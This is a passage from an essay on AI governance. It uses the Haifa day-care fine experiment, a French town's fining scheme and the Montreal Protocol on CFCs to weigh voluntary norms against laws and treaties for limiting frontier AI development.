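The Israeli day-care centres in the section on national law are the best-known case of a penalty that made behaviour worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind if a parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were ten or more minutes late, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

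These are the average numbers of late parents per centre each week, calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents felt they were buying the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents took the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. Before it, they might have worried that the centre would expel their child if they were late too often. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

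Either could apply to AI. In the example above, norms alone are enough to make A comply as long as its rivals do, because its *r* of 11 exceeds 10. Suppose a new law adds an expected penalty of 3, but A's *r* falls to 6. The total is then 9, which is below 10, so A breaks the rule. A developer can also learn from a low maximum fine, like the $1 million in California's SB 53, the worst penalty it could face under that law, though other laws may still apply.

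The experiment does not rule out all fines, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough one to reduce lateness. In later survey experiments with a similar scenario, people said that a fine would make them late less often. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports the same result in practice in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, where late collections at the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month to 96 after it began fining parents in 2013.

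The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and explained that lateness was unfair to the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. It introduced these measures everywhere at once, so we can't tell which one worked, or whether something else changed that year. Still, the scheme shows that a penalty can accompany a moral appeal without destroying it. A fine on AI developers could rise with revenue and repeated breaches, and come with an explanation of whom the breach endangered.

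Norms can also weaken enforcement if a voluntary promise replaces a law. European governments accepted voluntary codes from the makers of ozone-damaging chemicals while the United States was banning some uses, as Sunstein (2007) recounts in a comparison of two environmental treaties.

### How the ozone treaty combined them

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would mean more skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 eventually brought CFCs under control everywhere.

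American consumers reacted first and cut their demand for spray cans by more than half. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. This threatened up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. In 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays.

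Then new estimates suggested that the damage would be smaller than scientists had feared, and public pressure faded. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes, which customers wouldn't buy while CFCs were cheaper. But the 1978 ban stayed in force, so some of what consumers had achieved lasted after they lost interest.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the prospect of new American regulation returned. DuPont changed sides in 1986 and supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had seen a way to make money. CFCs were no longer very profitable. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, but they would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. Sunstein thinks public relations probably mattered as well.

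The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Poorer countries got ten extra years and later a fund, initially $400 million, to help them switch. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than 90% of the problem. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes the fund as a way to encourage them to join.

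Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade restrictions. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. A non-member could avoid the trade bans by proving that it followed the treaty's rules, so the bans penalised its conduct rather than its refusal to sign.

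The economist Scott Barrett thinks the trade measures helped because they dealt with free riders. Countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", he says in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The trade bans gave them that assurance, since a factory that moved to a non-member would lose most of its customers. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000.

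It is hard to say how much each part contributed. Many countries cut their use earlier and further than the treaty required, so threats probably weren't their main reason. The trade bans and the aid probably mattered more to countries that had less to gain.

### Where AI differs

The most important difference is that the United States expected to gain by acting alone. The government estimated that the ozone controls would cost it $21 billion and bring benefits worth $1,373 billion if only the United States adopted them, or $3,575 billion if the treaty took effect. These figures rest on uncertain forecasts of cancer deaths more than a century ahead, but the costs could have been many times higher without changing the conclusion. Sunstein therefore argues that ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. A country that slows frontier AI alone may give up its lead and still face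 the danger from someone else's model.

DuPont also had a substitute to sell. No substitute for frontier AI would give customers the same abilities without the same risks. Still, some developers could profit from strict rules if they were better than their rivals at making safe systems. Campaigners for AI rules may need these companies as allies, in what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". But campaigners should expect the companies to prefer rules that suit their own products.

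Shoppers gave up very little when they switched to another kind of deodorant, and they could easily imagine skin cancer. People who use AI at work would give up more, for a danger that is harder to picture.

CFCs are also easier to detect than secret training runs, because they mix into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Scientists discovered unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, this way in 2018. According to EIA (2025), a group that investigates environmental crime, the discovery led the treaty's members to identify several weaknesses in its institutions.

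The trade measures would be the easiest part for governments to copy, and the draft treaty on superintelligence already applies similar measures to chips. Barrett argues that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change put every sector and gas into one agreement, so it could be enforced only as well as its weakest part. By the same reasoning, the draft treaty's limit on large training runs could be stronger if its research ban, which is harder to enforce, were in a separate agreement. But better training methods could then make the limit obsolete.

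### Which should come first?

Fauchet wants the leading developers to first agree on limits and how to verify them, and then take the agreement to governments in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Companies can start immediately, and they know which tests are practical. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar. They paused some experiments, and their funder later turned their principles into rules.

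But Fauchet also says he doesn't trust the industry to police itself, so the first step of his plan is the one he trusts least. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, raised another problem in a response to Amodei's September essay, which Huamani and Chan quote. He objects to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver from competition law. A company that had no say in those rules would have less reason to feel bound by them.

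A voluntary agreement could still work until a law replaces it, if the law comes soon enough. Suppose the leaders stop completely and the holdout is 18 months behind. If a law that covers the holdout takes effect after 12 months, the holdout never takes the lead. If the law takes 24 months, the holdout would lead for the last six, and the leaders would probably start again before the law took effect.

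Starting with law avoids that gap, at least inside one country. A law can also change what companies want. By the mid-1980s, the American ban on most CFC sprays had left DuPont with less to lose from an international treaty than its European rivals had. But American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. A developer facing strict rules at home would likewise have a reason to support them abroad, but it would also have a reason to oppose the domestic rules before they pass. A federal AI law passed before 2029 would probably need Trump's signature.

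In the ozone case, public pressure led companies to act before there was any federal ban. The public is already worried about AI, but much of its anger is about electricity bills and data centres. Campaigners could spend years turning that anger into support for limits on training. If they wait for that support before asking for anything else, they may miss the period when developers are still willing to hold back.

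I would start with norms, because developers can act on them now, while pushing for laws wherever a legislature is willing to pass them. In the ozone case, consumer pressure lasted a few years, but the ban it helped to produce was still in force when the next alarming discovery came. This suggests that voluntary limits on AI should lead to something that outlasts public concern, such as a legal right of access for evaluators. An agreement that companies offer instead of a law would work against this, as Europe's voluntary codes on CFCs did.

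Developers could make their intentions clear by publishing a draft law alongside any voluntary limit and saying how long they expect to keep to the limit without a law. Legislators would then know how long they had to pass one.
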